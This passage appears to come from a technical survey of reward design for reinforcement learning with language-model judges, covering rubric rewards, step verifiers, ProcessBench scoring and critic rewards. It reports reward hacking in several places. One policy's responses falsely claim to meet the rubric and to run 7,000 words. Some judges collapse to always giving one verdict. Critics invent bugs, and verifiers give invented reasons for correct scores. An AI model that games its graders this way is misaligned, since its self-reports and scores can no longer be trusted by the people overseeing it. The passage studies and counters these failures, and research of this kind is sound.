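$$E[\tilde{u}_i] = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \text{Var}[\tilde{u}_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

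On average, dropout only shrinks the advantage by a constant factor, which GRPO's normalisation largely cancels, so its main effect is to add noise. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 8, one from a single criterion and the other from eight criteria worth 1 each. With f = 0.5, both average 4, but the first has a standard deviation of 4 and the second 1.4. Dropout therefore makes a trick aimed at one criterion less reliable. By the same formula, it does little against a policy that collects many easily met criteria at once, which is how the medical policies went wrong. Yang and colleagues present this account as motivation and say they haven't established the mechanism.

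Duplicate criteria weaken dropout further. If three criteria cover nearly the same thing, randomly dropping half the list removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's scores at every model size. Dropping 60% of the criteria did worse than dropping none, as did an alternative method that gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most.

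### Responses that grade themselves

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found a policy that got credit from the judge on every criterion with the same few sentences. They first trained a model to imitate answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, and then trained it with a summed rubric reward on science questions. The judge gave full marks to one response to a question about a derivation in statistical physics. The response described what a good answer would contain, and claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the rubric criteria.

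By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of this policy's responses. The researchers regraded the flagged responses with the same judge, this time telling it not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance, and the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. They had prepared another policy by matching the larger model's word-by-word probabilities on text that the smaller model had written itself. Only 1.7% of that policy's responses were flagged, and its score fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

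Requiring all the criteria together doesn't protect against this, because it is the kind of shared error described earlier. For their final comparison, Wang and colleagues had a separate judge quote the text that met each content-based criterion, and they checked the quotations against the response.

Checking the claim about 7,000 words needed no judge, because a program can count words. For constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word, neither the sum nor the product gives vacuous credit, so the remaining question is which to use. Suppose a prompt asks for a recipe in under 100 words, in exactly five steps, without the letter "e", and the policy meets these constraints 95%, 90% and 2% of the time, independently. It meets 0.62 of the constraints on average, and it could raise that to 0.67 by always meeting the two easy ones and never meeting the third.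 Rewarding only recipes that meet all three removes that easy gain, but about 87% of groups of eight recipes would then contain no rewarded recipe and give the policy nothing to learn from.

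## Reward models rewarded for the share of correct verdicts

Ordinary code can't reliably check whether a proof step follows or a medical explanation is sound, so developers use a language model as the judge. They can also train this judge with reinforcement learning. The judge is then the policy, and the units of its output are verdicts, such as "correct" or "incorrect" for each step of a solution. Its reward can be the share of verdicts that match trusted labels, or it can be 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise.

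A judge in training can exploit its own reward, just as the policies in earlier sections exploit step judges and rubric judges. The judge can do so more easily, because each verdict has only two possible values and the same one is right in most cases.

### A judge that accepts everything

Suppose half of all 20-step solutions contain one wrong step and the other half contain none. A judge that calls every step correct gets all 20 verdicts right on a sound solution and 19 on a flawed one. Its average reward is 97.5% if it is rewarded for the share of correct verdicts, but 50% under exact match, which requires every verdict to be right. If the solutions have n steps and half still contain one wrong step, the judge's average share is 1 − 1/(2n), which reaches 99.5% at 100 steps.

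Suppose a second judge catches 60% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. Only 2.5% of all steps are wrong, so its share of correct verdicts is 0.975 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.60 = 0.94. Training on this share would favor the judge that accepts every step, which scores 0.975.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, gives a formula for how much a judge's errors weaken the training of another model. If the judge accepts wrong work at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects right work at a rate ρ⁻, the training signal shrinks by the factor

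$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

J is the factor 1 − a − b from the earlier discussion of false alarms and false passes. The judge that accepts everything has J = 0, so a policy learns nothing from it, while the second judge has J = 0.55. The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether the work is correct. If they also depend on something like its format, the policy can learn to trigger those errors.

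Exact match discourages a judge from accepting everything only up to a certain solution length. A judge that gets each verdict right 97% of the time, independently, earns 0.54 on 20-step solutions, slightly more than the 0.50 for accepting everything. On 50-step solutions it earns 0.22, while accepting everything still earns 0.50. To do better than that, a judge has to get about 98.6% of its verdicts right.

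Constant answers have also appeared in practice. *Critique to Verify* (2025) trained a judge to label a solution's final answer True or False. When about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, the judge quickly drifted toward answering False to everything. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this. The judge gave only one verdict per solution, so partial credit can't have caused the drift.

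This can happen because GRPO compares several judgments of the same solution, reinforcing "False" when the solution is wrong and "True" when it is right. Until the judge can tell wrong solutions from right ones, it is pushed toward "False" three times as often as toward "True". Once all its judgments of a right solution are "False", they all earn 0, so that group no longer pushes it toward "True".

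*StepWiser* (2025) rewarded its judge for each step verdict that matched a label. In one of its datasets, 70.2% of the labels were "correct", so a judge could earn an average reward of 0.70 by always answering "correct". The researchers discarded the surplus "correct" labels and found this essential for stable training. *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a judge and a policy together, saw a similar collapse toward one answer and weighted each class by the inverse square root of its size. With 12 wrong and 4 right solutions, this reduces the imbalance from 3:1 to about 1.7:1.

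### Rewards that depend on finding the error

Balancing correct and flawed solutions doesn't balance right and wrong steps, since most steps in a flawed solution may still be right. To account for this, developers can score the right and wrong steps separately. R_c is the fraction of right steps that the judge calls correct, and R_i is the fraction of wrong steps that it calls incorrect. The table shows scores for five judgments of a 20-step solution in which only step 12 is wrong. F1 here measures how well the steps the judge flags match the steps that are wrong.

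| Judgment | Share of verdicts | Average of R_c and R_i | F1 | R_c × R_i | All verdicts right | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every step incorrect | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only step 13 incorrect | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 12 and three earlier steps incorrect | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Only step 12 incorrect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

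If a judge is rewarded for the share of correct verdicts, it scores lower for finding the error and raising three false alarms than for flagging nothing. The average of R_c and R_i fixes this. Calculated over a whole dataset, it equals (1 + J)/2, so it rises with the signal that the judge would give a policy. But a judge that always gives the same verdict still gets half credit on each flawed solution, whereas it would get none under the product of R_c and R_i.

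Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used the product to train judges of mathematical proofs. A language model wrote 10,634 proofs in ordinary language, with a formal version of each step. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, then tested the formal steps. The steps before the first failure got the label "correct", and the failed step and all later ones got "incorrect". The judge sees only the ordinary language. Its reward is

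$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{overall verdict right}]$$

where R_step is R_c × R_i for a flawed proof. For a sound proof, R_step is 1 if the judge accepts every step and 0 otherwise. If the last two of six steps are wrong and the judge flags only the sixth, R_c is 1, R_i is 0.5 and the reward is 0.65. A judge that accepts everything earns 1 on sound proofs and 0 on flawed ones.

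This reward still gives a lot of credit for a vague judgment. Suppose a judge knows that a 20-step proof is flawed but doesn't know where, and the first error is equally likely to be at any step. If it calls the second half incorrect, the average R_step is 0.69 and the total reward is 0.79. Under exact match, the same judgment would earn a reward of 1 only one time in twenty.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested their judges by exact match, which gives vague judgments no credit. Training raised the share of 200 held-out proofs that a 4-billion-parameter judge labelled perfectly from 48.2% to 74.7%. Training with the same reward on Lightman and colleagues' human-labelled steps raised it only to 60.3%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't train a judge with the plain share of correct labels as its reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much the product reward contributed.

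The reward also didn't prevent leniency on unfamiliar text. The judge trained on the human labels accepted about 79% of a set of proofs for olympiad problems, although human graders had marked only 30% as fully correct.

A judge can also learn shortcuts from its training data. Some flawed proofs in *LeanPRM* contained a word such as "unjustified" that revealed the error, so a judge could have earned the reward by spotting it. The researchers removed these proofs, which made up 55.2% of the flawed proofs generated by an earlier method and 2.3% of those generated by the later one. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), datasets often cut a solution off at its first error. In such data only the last step can be wrong, so a judge can accept all the others without checking them.

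### How ProcessBench scores judges

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test for judges of mathematical reasoning. It has 3,400 solutions written by twelve language models. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as correct. Zheng and colleagues asked only for the first error because later steps are hard to classify, since a step can apply valid algebra to a wrong number from an earlier line.

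A judge gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names the right step, and for a correct solution only if it accepts every step. If a is its accuracy on flawed solutions and b its accuracy on correct ones, its score is the harmonic mean

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

which is near 0 if either accuracy is. On the hardest of the four sets of problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted 98.3% of the correct solutions but located only 0.9% of the errors, for an F1 of 1.8. Llama-3.1-8B went to the other extreme, with 0.8% and 32.0%, for an F1 of 1.6. In that set, 76% of the solutions were flawed and they averaged 8.6 steps. If only the first error counted as wrong, accepting every step would get roughly 90% of the verdicts right.

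*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls accepting a flawed solution an under-critical mistake and rejecting a correct one an over-critical mistake. It adds a third kind, rejecting a flawed solution but naming the wrong step. A reward based only on the overall verdict doesn't penalize this third mistake.

ProcessBench also shows why judges shouldn't learn from final answers alone. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest problems. A judge rewarded for predicting whether the final answer is right would learn to accept these flawed solutions.

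OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest average F1 in the original tests, at 87.9. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran newer models in 2026, three Claude models scored between 84.5 and 84.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.8. The prompts differed, and the expert labels may contain errors on the hardest problems, so these scores are weak evidence that newer models are worse judges.

### Votes on steps against votes on the verdict

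A judge trained by imitation has no reward to exploit, but researchers face the same choice when they decide which judgments it should imitate. To build the reward models for *ScalePRM*, Rahman and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model judge each solution 16 times and compared two ways of choosing one of the 16 judgments as a training example.

Voting on the whole verdict finds the majority answer on whether the solution is correct, then randomly picks a judgment that gave that answer. That judgment can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Voting on steps finds the majority answer for each step, then picks a judgment that matches the majority on every step.

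The table gives the average F1 on ProcessBench for models trained on each set of examples.

| Training examples | Verdicts only | Verdicts with written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment, no vote | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Vote on the whole verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One judgment made with the known answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Most of the gain came from voting on the verdict. Voting on steps added only 0.9 and 0.7 points more, which could be chance on a test of this size. Giving the judging model the known answer helped less than either kind of voting. Rahman and colleagues say this is because the model then marked flawed steps as correct when the final answer was right, and sound steps as incorrect when the final answer was wrong.

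The researchers also labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves, without seeing the generated labels. Step votes matched their labels on 89% of the steps, and single judgments matched on 76%. This supports voting, but it doesn't compare step votes with verdict votes. The agreement rate is also a share of steps, so it has the weakness described above. If half of these solutions had one wrong step and the rest had none, a judge that accepted every step would agree on about 95%.

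Requiring one judgment to match the majority on every step becomes impractical for long solutions. If each judgment has an independent 95% chance of matching the majority on each step, at least one of 16 judgments will match it on every step of a 20-step solution almost every time. For 100-step solutions, this happens for only about 9% of them.

The judge without written reasons had the higher F1, but the policy trained with it did worse on the mathematics tests described earlier. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a judge's accuracy may not predict how well it works in training.

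### Critics paid for each flaw they report

A critic differs from a step judge because it chooses how many units to produce. It reads an answer and lists flaws, so it faces the same temptation to pad as a policy writing a biography. Suppose each real flaw it reports earns 1 and each invented one costs c. If a suspected flaw is real with probability q, reporting it pays when

$$q > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

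With no penalty, the critic raises its expected reward by reporting any suspicion. With a penalty of c = 1, it should report only when it is at least 50% sure, and with c = 3, only when it is at least 75% sure.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied this tradeoff at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that reviews code. They had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code so that the raters would know of at least one real flaw. Contractors then rated competing critiques, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those ratings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic against it.

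The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch the inserted bug and the more likely it was to include invented bugs or trivial complaints. Reinforcement learning alone produced a cautious critic whose claims were more accurate but which sometimes missed more than ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues therefore generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

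$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of flagged passages}$$

Here λ is a bonus for each passage a critique flags, whether or not the flaw is real, so only the reward model score counted against false claims. Raising λ made critiques more complete but also led to more invented bugs. The bonus affected only the choice among finished critiques, so the critic couldn't learn to inflate its list of flaws during training.

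On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, but the model invented bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and invented fewer. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between catching and inventing bugs would work best for training other models, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

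### The right score for invented reasons

*DeepSeekMath-V2* shows what can happen when a critic's reward depends only on its conclusion. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then score it 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. If mathematicians had given the proof a score s and the verifier gave s′, the reward was

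$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that the output was in the right format. This is partial credit for being close, and it favors hedging. A verifier that thinks a proof is either perfect or worthless, with equal probability, earns 0.5 on average whichever score it gives. If there is also a 10% chance that the true score is 0.5, answering 0.5 earns 0.55 and either extreme still earns 0.5. A reward for exact matches would give 0.1 for the hedge and 0.45 for an extreme.

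Shao and colleagues identified a different flaw. The verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, invent the problems it listed and still earn the full reward. They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of verifier reports. It checks whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward multiplied the terms:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

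A report with a correct score but invented reasons now earns no reward if the meta-verifier rates it 0. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores in them stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also measured that quality, so some of the gain could come from reports that get high ratings without being better.

They also rewarded the model that writes the proofs for judging its own work, with 76% of the weight on the proof's score and 24% on the accuracy of the self-assessment. If a proof is worthless, the model can still earn 0.24 by rating it as worthless, but it earns 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. Before this change, the model tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

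For later rounds of training, Shao and colleagues labelled new proofs automatically by running the verifier several times on each one. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier upheld enough of the reports giving that score. It got a score of 1 only if no run found a legitimate problem. Repeated checks make it harder for a flawed proof to pass, but it can still pass if every run misses the same flaw.

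### Longer text to judge

Longer solutions give a judge more chances to reject a correct step and more steps to search for an error. ProcessBench shows this effect indirectly, because its harder sets also have longer solutions. The table shows the results for a 72-billion-parameter open model and for o1-mini.

| Problem set | Steps in flawed solutions | Qwen2.5-72B, errors located | Qwen2.5-72B, correct solutions accepted | o1-mini, errors located | o1-mini, correct solutions accepted |
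|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 62.8% | 96.9% | 88.9% | 97.9% |
| MATH | 6.8 | 46.3% | 93.1% | 83.5% | 95.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 38.7% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 95.6% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 36.6% | 90.9% | 74.8% | 91.7% |

Both models got much worse at locating errors but only slightly worse at accepting correct solutions. Difficulty probably explains much of this, because both models located fewer of the errors in Omni-MATH's flawed solutions than in OlympiadBench's, even though Omni-MATH's are slightly shorter.

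Small error rates could still add up in longer text. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 92.6% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, which averaged 8.7 steps. That is roughly one false alarm per 110 steps. At that rate, it would accept about 64% of correct 50-step solutions and 41% of correct 100-step ones. This extrapolation assumes that false alarms are independent and equally likely at every step.

Rahman and colleagues saw a judge err in the other direction. In one of their runs, the policy's solutions kept getting longer, and the judge had trouble evaluating them and marked only a few steps as incorrect. The reward was supposed to discourage wrong steps in failed solutions, but it could discourage only the few that the judge had marked.
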